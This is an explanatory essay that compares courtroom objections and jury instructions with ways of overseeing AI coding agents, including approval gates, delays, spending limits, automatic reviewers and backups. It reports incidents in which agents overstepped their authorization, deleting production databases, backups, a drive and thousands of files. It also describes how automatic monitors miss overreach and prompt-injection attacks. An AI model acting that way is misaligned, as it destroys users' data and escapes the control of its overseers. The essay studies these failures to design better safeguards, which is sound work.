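Between 8:01 a.m. and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that referred to the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display that limit or raise an alarm when the account exceeded it. The screen also could not stop orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

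The staff then looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It also faulted Knight for lacking a limit that would automatically block further orders.

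Forty-five minutes is much longer than half a second, but it was not enough for people who didn't understand what they were seeing. Courts avoid this problem by stopping the testimony first and discussing the objection afterward. Anyone supervising an agent should likewise be able to halt it on suspicion and look for the cause afterward. A mistaken halt usually just causes delay, although halting a system that runs something like a hospital's equipment could itself be dangerous.

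### Holding the action

A gate works however fast the agent is, because the agent has to wait for approval. If Railway had held the deletion request until somebody at PocketOS approved it, the database would have been equally safe whether the deletion took nine seconds or nine milliseconds.

A veto window can also work if it gives the person enough time to object. Crane notified Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so the 48-hour delay on deletions made through Railway's website would have been long enough. Railway has since extended the delay to deletions made through its API. Abdelwahab's general advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast." A delay is less useful if the loss is hard to notice. If an agent deleted an archive that people open once a year, 48 hours would probably pass before anyone missed it.

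Either kind of veto point has to cover every route to the action, or a fast agent may happen on an uncovered one. It also has to require a confirmation that the agent can't give itself. Crane wants companies to require this, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. But an agent can type a name, and some agents can read their users' email, so a prompt on a separate phone would be safer.

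Another difficulty, raised by the Claude Code incident, is that one approval can start thousands of actions. Even if the agent had asked the developer for approval, it might have said only that it wanted to run a cleanup script. Approval would have started 55,550 deletions, with no later chance to object. A trial run that followed the same links and counted the files without deleting them could have revealed the danger. The old copy held 7,332 files, so a request to delete 55,550 would have looked wrong even to someone who didn't know what a Windows junction was.

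### More requests than anyone can read

Gates shift the problem of speed to the reviewer, because a faster agent reaches more actions that need approval in the same time, even if the proportion of risky ones doesn't change.

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and its designer holds 5% of them for review. The office manager then gets 30 requests an hour and, at 20 seconds each, spends 10 minutes reviewing them. Ten such agents would create 100 minutes of review every hour, which is more than one manager can do.

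| Agents | Requests an hour | Review time needed each hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 90 | 30 minutes |
| 6 | 180 | 60 minutes |
| 10 | 300 | 100 minutes |

These numbers are invented, but 20 seconds is near the low end of the median times in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. To keep up with ten agents, the manager would have to make a decision every 12 seconds, with no breaks and no other work.

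If the manager keeps to 20 seconds per request, the agents have to slow down, because one person can review at most 180 requests an hour. If each agent stops at every gate, the ten together can take only 3,600 actions an hour instead of 6,000. The company is then paying for ten agents and getting the work of six, so somebody will soon suggest approving requests faster or removing some gates.

A veto window lets the agents keep their speed, but the manager can lose the chance to object. Suppose 30 requests arrive at once, each with a five-minute window. If the manager reads only 15 before time runs out, the other 15 actions go ahead without review.

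Holding fewer actions greatly reduces the manager's workload. If the designer held only 0.8% of them, the share that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's study of tool calls, ten agents would produce 48 requests an hour, which would take the manager 16 minutes to review. But at a hundred agents, the manager would again need 160 minutes of every hour. A company that adds agents therefore has to add reviewers or keep reducing the share of actions that a person sees.

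### Switching the prompts off

Many users have already reduced that share themselves. In Claude Code, they can write an allow-rule, which lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. The percentage of users with such a rule was rising by roughly five points every five weeks.

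Few users had only narrow rules. About 5% had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python. The second rule is nearly as broad as the first, because the agent can write the program itself. Under that rule, the agent could run a cleanup script like the one in September without asking the user, if it wrote the script in Python.

Users started Claude Code with its permission checks bypassed in 25% of interactive sessions, and 62% of users had at some time either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 25% is a share of sessions, not people, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it.

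We can't tell from the figures why people switched off the prompts. Some may have been working on a disposable copy, where a mistake would do no harm and switching them off was sensible. Others were probably tired of being interrupted. Anthropic writes that developers have to answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, and that the software company Gusto adopted an automatic check because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely. People who leave the prompts on catch fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on.

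A gate gives no protection when someone bypasses it, however good the reviewer is. In the earlier example, the office manager's gate stopped 48% of dangerous actions. If the manager bypassed it in a quarter of sessions, and dangerous actions were equally common in bypassed and gated sessions, it would stop only 36%.

Designers should therefore expect users to switch off a gate that constantly interrupts them, and should keep the gates for irreversible actions separate from the rest. A user tired of approving file searches could then turn off those prompts without also allowing the agent to delete a database. Such a gate is strongest outside the user's own software. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, takes effect on Railway's side, so it applies whatever allow-rules its customers have written.

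### One witness at a time

Trials seldom have this problem because one witness answers one question at a time. Each trial also has its own lawyers, so a second trial doesn't divide their attention. Assigning ten agents to one reviewer is more like asking one lawyer to try ten cases at once.

The judge can also slow the pace, such as by telling a witness to pause before answering or by sending the jury out while the lawyers argue. Lawyers may also object that a question "calls for a narrative." If the cyclist's lawyer asks the shopkeeper to "tell us everything about that afternoon," the shopkeeper might repeat the customer's remark in the middle of a long answer, before anyone can object. The judge can require narrower questions, so that the other side has a chance to object to each one.

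A script that deletes thousands of files after one approval is much like a narrative answer, and a designer can break it up in a similar way. The software could make the agent ask again after every 100 deletions and show which folders it has reached. Or it could limit the agent to 100 deletions a minute. At that rate, the September script would have needed more than nine hours to delete its 55,550 files, and a developer who checked after an hour could have saved nearly 50,000 of them.

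Slowing the agent down does little harm if nobody is waiting for the cleanup to finish. If an agent is moving a company's data overnight and has to be done by morning, a trial run and a single well-informed approval would work better. A limit on the number of deletions would also not have helped PocketOS, because the agent there made only one.

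## Ruling in advance and checking automatically

A lawyer who expects a harmful question can ask the judge to forbid the evidence before the trial, or while the jury is out of the room. This request is called a motion in limine, from the Latin for "at the threshold," and the judge's answer is an advance ruling. If the van driver's lawyer learns before the trial that the shopkeeper will repeat the customer's remark about the traffic light, the judge can order everyone to keep the remark out, so nobody needs to object in half a second.

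Judges grant such orders because a later remedy may not work. The federal courts' glossary, quoted in Public.Law's *motion in limine*, defines the motion as a request to exclude evidence so prejudicial that the judge could not stop it from unduly influencing the jury. A California court quoted in ACLU of Northern California's *Motions in Limine* (2025) wanted to avoid "the obviously futile attempt to 'unring the bell.'" Designers of AI agents can also make some decisions before the agent starts work.

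### When an advance ruling is final

Under Rule 103(b), a lawyer doesn't have to repeat an objection after a definitive ruling, even if the judge ruled before the trial. Courts disagreed about pretrial rulings until an amendment in 2000. According to the committee note in Justia's *Rule 103*, a lawyer must still raise the matter again if the ruling was only provisional, and must ask the judge if it isn't clear whether the ruling was definitive. The note cites a case in which the judge told the plaintiffs' lawyer not to reargue every ruling but had said at the outset that all rulings were tentative. The appeals court pointed out that the lawyer had never asked for clarification.

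*Motions in Limine*, an article by the law firm Carlton Fields, warns lawyers against becoming complacent after winning or losing such a motion, because the drafters themselves called the word "definitive" "fuzzy around the edges." States also differ. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2024) explained that a motion in limine alone preserves nothing for appeal, whether or not the judge grants it. The State of Indiana's *Proposed amendment to Indiana Rules of Evidence* (2025) would let definitive pretrial rulings stand without a new objection.

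Even a definitive ruling covers only the facts the judge had at the time. If those facts change materially, the lawyer has to object again. A ruling can also depend on facts that nobody knows yet, as in *Luce v. United States* (1984). Luce, on trial for drug offenses, asked the judge to stop the prosecution from mentioning an earlier drug conviction if he testified. The judge was prepared to exclude the conviction if Luce only explained why he had tried to run from the police, but not if he denied any past involvement with drugs. Luce did not testify, and the Supreme Court refused to review the ruling, partly because nobody could know what he would have said.

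Lawyers also have to object at trial when a witness violates an advance ruling. In *United States v. Lara* (Higginson, 2022), two sisters had tried to drive more than 38 kilograms of methamphetamine across the Mexican border in a truck's tires. Before trial, their lawyers won an order barring a Border Patrol agent from giving an opinion on what the sisters knew (LexBlog, 2022). The agent testified anyway that they probably knew about the drugs, and neither lawyer objected. The appeals court therefore reviewed the testimony only for plain error. It agreed that the testimony was clearly improper but upheld the convictions because there was considerable other evidence. The court added that the government could not have shown the mistake was harmless if the lawyers had objected.

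A prohibition built into an agent's software can block an action even when no one is paying attention. But it handles surprises worse, because it keeps applying to facts its author didn't anticipate, when a judge could change the ruling.

### What people can decide before the agent starts

Designers and users have several ways to decide in advance, and each leaves different questions open.

| Decision | Example | What it settles | What it leaves open |
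|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | "Archive the invoices from before 2019, then delete the duplicates" | The goal and the main steps | Anything the agent discovers along the way |
| Fixed prohibition | Never delete the live customer database | One kind of action, in every situation | Harm by a route the rule doesn't cover, and the rare case where the action is right |
| Spending limit | $2,000 per payment and $10,000 in any 24 hours | The most the agent can spend | Whether a payment below the limit is proper |
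| Narrow standing permission | The agent may run the project's own tests | A routine action that would otherwise need approval each time | What the tests do if somebody changes their code |

A person reading a plan can think about the whole task, and changing the plan is easy because the agent hasn't done the work yet. That may help explain why Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. Not every rejected plan is dangerous, though, and Anthropic didn't report how many were. To find out how well people catch dangerous plans, somebody would have to plant dangerous steps in them, as the research vendor did with single commands.

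Prohibitions work best when software can recognize the forbidden action without interpreting it. A rule against deleting a named database is easier to apply than a rule against leaking secrets, which requires judging what is secret and who counts as an outsider. Anthropic lists leaks among the actions that Claude Code's automatic check should never approve, even if the user asks. A user who still wants to send the data has to switch to another mode or run the command personally.

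Standing permissions are useful if they are narrow. *Auto-review*, part of OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, recommends allowing a specific command, such as the one that runs a project's tests, rather than every command that begins with "python." Allowing every python command is like a judge ruling before the trial that the shopkeeper may say anything, but *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had done so.

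### Limits that apply before each order

Stockbrokers already have to enforce advance limits at machine speed. The SEC's 2010 market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The broker's systems must block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit before it reaches the market. They must also reject orders with a price or size outside set bounds, and orders that appear to be duplicates. In general, the broker has to control these checks directly, so that a customer can't loosen them to trade faster, and has to review them regularly.

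Under this system, people choose the limits when they have time to think, and software applies them to each order in a fraction of a second, so nobody approves orders one by one.

A company could protect its payments in the same way. Suppose it lets an agent pay suppliers up to $2,000 at a time and $10,000 in any 24 hours, and blocks a second payment of the same amount to the same supplier within a week. If the agent malfunctions at midnight while everyone is asleep, the company can lose at most $10,000 by morning. A human reviewer can't guarantee that, because they have to recognize each bad payment. But the limits would still let the agent pay a forged invoice for $1,900, so they cap the loss without preventing it.

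The daily total needs a limit because small payments add up, as Knight Capital's orders did. The agent must not be able to raise its own limits, which is a reason to set them at the bank rather than in a file on the agent's computer.

Limits work less well for deletions and disclosures, because one deletion can destroy a whole database, as happened at PocketOS, and one email can expose every customer's data.

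### How Claude Code's automatic check works

Many dangerous actions break no written rule. For these, Anthropic's auto mode has a second AI model review the agent's proposed actions in place of the user, as described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026).

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow permissions. The system ignores permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
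2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers can usually review and undo them using the project's saved history.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. The filter answers only yes or no to blocking the action, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the same model looks at it again, reasons about it step by step, and makes the final decision.

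The model checks each action against more than twenty rules, which cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. It also considers what the user authorized, which it is supposed to interpret narrowly. In one example based on Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, which the check is designed to block because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

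In the March design, the checking model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the model to approve something, and it removes the results of the tool calls because a web page or file might contain an attacker's instructions. Including this material also made the model worse at catching overreach in Anthropic's tests. But without it, the model can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. By August, Anthropic had restored some of the missing context. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the model now receives information about the work that could be lost.

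The agent can continue the task after a block. Like a specific objection in court, the block comes with a reason. The agent also receives an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the system returns the decision to the user. If there is no user to ask, the process ends.

### What the check gets wrong

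Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 actions Claude Code took for the company's employees, 52 real actions in which the agent overreached, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full system | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower review reduces the number of false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in the 10,000 real actions, but the full system misses more than twice as many overreaching actions as the check would alone.

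Whether this is a good trade depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose again that one action in a thousand is harmful and that each wrong refusal costs $5. Over a thousand actions, the slower review prevents about 81 wrong refusals, which saves $405, but it raises the chance of missing the harmful action by 10.4 percentage points. The fast filter alone would therefore be the better choice if the harmful action would cost more than about $3,900. A designer could keep the slower review for ordinary commands and, for irreversible ones, either make the fast filter's block final or send it to a person.

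The 17% represents about nine misses out of 52 actions, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterward. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the check may also be more likely to miss.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent overwrites the shared history of those changes, which the user didn't ask for. In other cases, the check treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the check's instructions, but every rewording it tried did more harm than good.

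Tying each approval to one exact action would avoid this mistake, much as courts confine an advance ruling to the facts behind it.

Miss rates were lower in later tests, which covered different kinds of danger. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks designed to get past the check. The check missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

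### A test on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues tested the check independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) and got a much worse result. They wrote 128 requests that a programmer might make, such as asking the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computer system shared with coworkers. Each simulated system contained some things the user had authorized the agent to change and others, often with similar names, that it had to leave alone.

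The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. The researchers counted 142 that went beyond what the user had authorized, and the system let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from what the researchers counted. Edits inside the project folder skip the model's review by design, and 51 of the unauthorized actions were edits of this kind. The designers assumed that such edits would be easy to undo, but in this test some project files recorded the state of a working system, so changing them could do real damage. Among the actions it reviewed, the model missed 64 of 91 unauthorized actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorized ones.

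The kind of request explains much of the remaining difference between the two rates. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A check that doesn't receive the results of the agent's searches often can't identify whose job the agent is about to cancel. Ji and colleagues stress that the two rates aren't directly comparable. They tested the version of the check available in April 2026, using one agent model and simulated tools. Another AI model judged which actions were authorized, and a person who rechecked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

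Users can't easily solve this by writing clearer requests, since the miss rate was 80.8% even for the most explicit ones. When the stakes were higher, the check became stricter, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8% while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with the check and 29.7% without any protection.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that other agents, too, consistently overstepped when given harmless but incomplete instructions, whichever model and agent software it tested. The best protection in such cases is probably to limit what the agent's account can do. If the account can't cancel a colleague's job, no check has to work out whose job it is.

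### Trying the action on a copy first

A check that reads only a command can also miss what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another with different settings it deletes the program's source code and its history.

Their system, Caper, runs each command in a closed-off environment after saving its state. It then gives an AI model a short report of what changed, which files the command read and what it tried to send. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise the system restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

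The test used 102 tasks in which a normal-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each had a harmless twin with the same request and command. When the reviewing model read only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it had the report of actual effects, harm fell to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and wrong blocks fell to 1.0% of the harmless ones. The median review took 3.2 seconds.

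Judges can do something similar. Under Rule 104(c), the judge must hear certain preliminary questions, such as whether a confession is admissible, where the jury can't listen. Rule 103(c) also lets the judge have a lawyer present excluded evidence in question-and-answer form. The judge then rules on the witness's answers instead of guessing what they would be.

This works for deletions because the system can restore a deleted file from the saved state. It helps less with emails and payments. A trial run can show that the agent tried to send something, and where, but a message can't be recalled once it is actually sent. Wu and colleagues also didn't test attackers who knew about the system, and a malicious program might do nothing harmful until it was outside the closed environment.

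### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI released a similar system for Codex in April 2026. When Codex tries to do something outside its sandbox, such as connect to a website or change a file elsewhere, a second agent, rather than the user, decides whether to allow it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At these rates, ten agents taking a combined 6,000 actions an hour would send a person about two requests an hour instead of 432.

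In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer blocked 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. Unlike Anthropic's March design, it normally receives the agent's messages and the results of the agent's tool calls. That helps it work out who owns what, but also gives a misguided or hijacked agent more opportunity to persuade the reviewer.

According to OpenAI, a user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of the exact action that the reviewer refused. This limit keeps the user's consent to one action from covering another. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again if its policy doesn't let users authorize that kind of action.

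Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both systems against hidden instructions from attackers. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, whereas 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer. Most of that gap seems to come from the agents themselves. Without an automatic check, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's reviewer therefore stopped many attacks that would have succeeded, while Anthropic's had almost none to stop. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

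### Whether software should do the objecting

An automatic check has clear advantages over a tired user. It takes seconds, doesn't tire, and can review a hundred agents as thoroughly as one. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, an automatic check caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did.

One objection is that the company selling the agent also writes most of the rules for the check. In court, the cyclist's lawyer doesn't choose who objects for the van driver. Anthropic benefits when its agent works without interruption, and it reports that among its business customers, programmers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. This interest makes outside tests like Ji and colleagues' more valuable, though it doesn't make Anthropic's results wrong. Customers can add their own rules, and OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy, so outsiders can see what the reviewer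 is supposed to block.

The check may also make the same mistakes as the agent. In Ji and colleagues' test, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model that Anthropic had described using for the check. A model that misreads a request when it acts may well misread it again when it reviews the action. Anthropic's misses fit this worry, since an overreaching agent and a lenient check both treat the user as having agreed to more than they did. Nobody has yet measured how much a reviewer from a different company would help. Trębacz and colleagues add that their reviewer can't be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides what it is doing.

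The third difficulty is that no person has made the decision. A records manager who approves a deletion can explain why, and has a reason to be careful next time. If an automatic check allows the deletion, the log shows only that the deletion passed the check. Some laws also require human oversight of certain AI systems, regardless of error rates.

These objections matter little for the thousands of commands that a programmer could easily undo, which in practice would often get no review otherwise, but much more for the few that could destroy a company's data. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team subscriptions in August 2026, and later versions start in it on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

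By default, a person sees an action only if the check keeps blocking the agent or the agent decides to ask. If the check wrongly allows a deletion, the deletion goes ahead without a person seeing it first. A company that wants a person to decide on deletions in its production database therefore has to take that decision away from the check. In Claude Code, it can add these deletions to the list of actions that auto mode never approves. Anyone who wants to make one then has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

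## Reversing an action after the chance to object has passed

Some bad actions will get past both the person and the automatic check. The outcome then depends on whether anyone can repair the damage and how soon they notice it. Courts have the same problem when a witness says something improper before any lawyer could have stopped it, as sometimes happens. The judge then tries to repair the damage by telling the jury to disregard what it heard. Researchers have been testing these instructions since the 1950s, and they work only partly.

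### Striking an answer

Suppose the cyclist's lawyer asks the shopkeeper, "What did you see?" and the shopkeeper replies, "A customer told me the van went through on red." The question was proper, so the van driver's lawyer had no reason to object to it but can now move to strike the answer. If the judge agrees, the answer is no longer evidence, and the judge tells the jury to disregard it. The words stay in the transcript because an appeal court may need to know what the jury heard.

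According to *The Law and Psychology of Jury Instructions* (Tanford, 1990), judges generally give this instruction as soon as the jury has heard the information, and may repeat it at the end of the trial. They use it when a witness mentions a defendant's criminal record, a lie-detector test or an offer to settle. They also use it for remarks by lawyers and spectators. In one Texas case, the victim's mother cried out from the audience that she hoped the defendant would burn in hell.

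A limiting instruction is narrower, because it lets the jury use the evidence for one purpose but not another. If the judge admitted the customer's remark only to explain why the shopkeeper ran into the street, the judge would tell the jury not to treat it as proof that the light was red.

If an instruction isn't enough, the judge can declare a mistrial, which ends the trial without a verdict and usually means starting again with a new jury. Courts are reluctant to do this. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) quotes a federal appeals court that presumes jurors will obey an instruction unless the defendant shows an "overwhelming probability" that they can't and a strong likelihood that the effect would be devastating. The shopkeeper's remark would probably not meet that test, but a remark that the driver had killed somebody in an earlier crash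 might.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided that instructing the jury is not enough for one kind of evidence. Temple Law's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* describes the rule, from *Bruton v. United States* (1968), which applies when two defendants are tried together and the jury hears a confession by one of them, who doesn't testify, that incriminates the other. The Court thought the risk that jurors would use the confession against the other defendant was too great, and the consequences too serious, to rely on an instruction not to.

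The instruction matters because appeals seldom correct errors about evidence, so a party hurt by an improper answer will usually get no other remedy. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count for 1990, when the federal trial courts held about 20,000 trials. Appeal courts reversed 30 verdicts because of such errors, 16 of them because the judge had wrongly admitted evidence. Many of the other trials had no serious error or no appeal, so the count doesn't measure how often instructions fail.

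### What jurors do with a struck answer

Many judges doubt that the instruction works. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that all practicing lawyers know it to be "unmitigated fiction." Another court compared it to throwing a skunk into the jury box and telling the jurors not to smell it.

An early experiment supported the doubters. Researchers at the University of Chicago ran simulated trials in which some juries learned that the defendant had insurance, the fact that Keith Ditmore let slip in *Beall v. Ditmore*. Tanford reports that the average award was $33,000 from juries that heard nothing about insurance, $37,000 from juries that heard about it without any instruction, and $46,000 from juries that the judge told to disregard it. The remark therefore added $4,000 to the average award and the instruction added another $9,000, most likely because it drew the jurors' attention to the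 insurance. Beall's lawyer, who asked an unrelated question before objecting, had some reason to worry about drawing attention to it.

Later studies found a milder effect. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and an instruction to disregard it did not effectively remove that influence. Steblay and colleagues, as quoted by Temple Law, call the remaining effect "small" but "quite robust." It appeared whether the evidence favored the prosecution or the defense.

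Instructions to ignore evidence that favored the prosecution seemed to work less well if the judge gave no reason for excluding it or indicated that it had been obtained illegally. One explanation is that jurors will ignore evidence they think is unreliable, but find it harder to ignore evidence that is probably true and was excluded for another reason.

Steblay and colleagues also found that when a lawyer objected and the judge admitted the evidence anyway, the evidence had a significant effect on verdicts. They concluded that the dispute made the evidence stand out more. A lawyer with a weak objection may therefore do better to say nothing, even if the evidence is damaging.

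Instructions still have a defender. Sklansky, in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), argues that they probably do work, though imperfectly and better in some conditions than in others. He thinks the usual view, that instructions are useless but courts have to pretend otherwise, has kept people from asking when they fail and how to improve them. It also makes senseless instructions easier to tolerate, since they seem no worse than the rest. (The legal brief reprinted by Temple Law quotes Sklansky's summary of the usual view in support of its argument, but he goes on to reject that view.)

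One reason for the usual view is the "story model," a theory that jurors fit the evidence into a story and interpret new evidence in light of it. If the customer's remark leads a juror to picture the van going through a red light, the juror may find the driver's testimony less believable. Striking the remark doesn't undo that second judgment. The theory plausibly explains why some influence survives, but it doesn't predict that an instruction will have no effect.

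Sklansky's position is closer to the pooled results than it first appears. Steblay and colleagues tested whether instructions eliminate the influence of the evidence. An instruction that removed most of that influence would fail their test but still be worth giving.

*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (*Behavioral Sciences*, January 2025) tried to improve the instruction to disregard inadmissible evidence by testing four additions in every combination. The additions were to arouse jurors' suspicion, give them a substantive reason to disregard the evidence, have them commit to disregarding it, and have them advise future jurors. The additions worked best together. A second experiment divided mock jurors in a hypothetical murder trial into four groups.

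| Group | Heard the inadmissible evidence? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Nothing |
| 2 | Yes | No objection |
| 3 | Yes | The usual instruction |
| 4 | Yes | The usual instruction and all four additions |

The fourth group convicted significantly less often than the comparison groups. This is promising, but the additions may have overcorrected. The ideal conviction rate is that of the first group, who never heard the evidence. A lower rate would mean the additions made jurors more reluctant to convict than the proper evidence justified.

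### Whether judges do better

A judge who rules on evidence usually has to hear it first, and in a trial without a jury the same judge then decides the case. Courts generally presume that judges can ignore what they have excluded. Wistrich and colleagues tested this in experiments and found that judges often could not.

The judges had difficulty disregarding five kinds of information:

- what a party had demanded at a settlement conference
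- a conversation protected by attorney-client privilege
- the sexual history of an alleged rape victim
- a plaintiff's criminal convictions
- information that the government had promised not to rely on at sentencing

The information influenced the judges' decisions even when somebody had reminded them that it was inadmissible or they had excluded it themselves. But they managed to ignore information that the police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer, and they ignored what a search had turned up when deciding whether there had been good enough grounds for it.

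Legal training may explain those two successes, since judges know why the rules exist and apply them often. It can't be the whole explanation, because judges also know why conversations with lawyers are privileged. The sentencing result supports a remedy Scalia suggested in *Puckett*, sending the sentencing to a different judge, which is safer than asking the first judge to disregard what the prosecutor said.

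An office manager who reviews an agent's requests may have the same difficulty. Suppose the agent asks to delete a folder of "old duplicates," then corrects itself and says the files are originals. The first description may still make the deletion seem harmless to the manager. A colleague who sees only the corrected request would be a better judge of it.

### Restoring, compensating and correcting

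The best way to repair an agent's mistake is to restore the earlier state from a backup or saved version. This doesn't depend on what anybody believes or remembers, but it requires a copy that survived the mistake.

Claude Code deleted the live system of a developer named Grigorev, including 2.5 years of records. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup*, it also deleted the database snapshots he was counting on as backups. He had to contact Amazon, whose support staff helped restore the data within about a day. Since then he has protected the system against deletion and set up periodic tests of whether he can restore the database. He also reviews every plan that Claude presents and runs any destructive command himself.

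In another case, Google's coding agent misread an instruction to clear a cache (a store of temporary files) and erased a user's whole drive. Tom's Hardware's *Google's agentic AI wipes user's entire hard drive without permission* reports that a recovery program could not restore any of the user's pictures, videos or other media files. The user advised others to be careful with the agent's "turbo mode."

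PocketOS also got its database back, which PC Gamer's *Here we go again* calls a "happy ending." Both Grigorev and PocketOS recovered their data because a hosting company could still retrieve it, which neither had planned for. A designer should treat such a rescue as luck. To find out whether a backup works, someone has to restore it to a spare machine before it is needed and check that the files open.

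Restoring a backup can also do harm, because it erases everything people did after the backup was made. For files that several people use, Waghmare and Sufi's method of removing only the agent's change is therefore better. For a command that affects only files, Wu and colleagues' system avoids most of the problem by checking the result before anyone else builds on it.

If the agent has paid a supplier twice, nobody can restore the earlier state, but the supplier can compensate for the mistake by refunding the second payment. The company then ends up about where it started, less a bank fee and some staff time. This depends on the supplier's cooperation. It also takes a new action, which can itself go wrong, so the agent should also need approval before it tries to correct its own double payment.

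An email that has reached a customer is harder to repair. Suppose the agent mistakenly tells one customer that another is behind on payments. The office manager can send a correction, but the customer has already read the first message, so the correction works only if it changes what the customer believes. A judge who strikes an answer the jury has already heard faces much the same problem. The research on jurors suggests explaining why the first message was wrong instead of just asking the customer to ignore it. If the message was accurate but confidential, a correction can't help much, and the manager may do better asking the recipient to delete it and warning the person it was about.

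### Delaying the part that can't be undone

A designer can make some irreversible actions reversible for a set time by splitting them into two steps. In a staged deletion, the software hides a folder from everyone and starts a timer. Anyone with permission can restore the folder until the timer runs out, when the software erases the data. Railway's 48-hour delay works this way. In delayed sending, a message waits in an outbox for a few minutes, and the sender can cancel it before it is sent.

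These two delays differ in how people learn of a mistake. A staged deletion makes the folder disappear at once, so the people who use it may notice that it is missing while it can still be recovered. A delayed message has no visible effect until it is sent, so somebody has to look in the outbox to catch a mistake. That delay is an ordinary veto window, with the usual problem that people don't read their notices.

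How long a staged deletion should last depends on how often people use the data. If they open a folder at random times, once every N days on average, the chance that someone opens it within T days is

1 − e^(−T/N).

| People open the folder | Noticed within 2 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 86% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Once a week | 25% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
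| Once a month | 6% | 63% | 95% |
| Once a year | 0.5% | 8% | 22% |

Forty-eight hours is enough for a database that runs a business, because customers complain within minutes. For the old contracts, which people might open once a year, even ninety days would usually be too short, so the designer needs an approval gate or a permanent copy.

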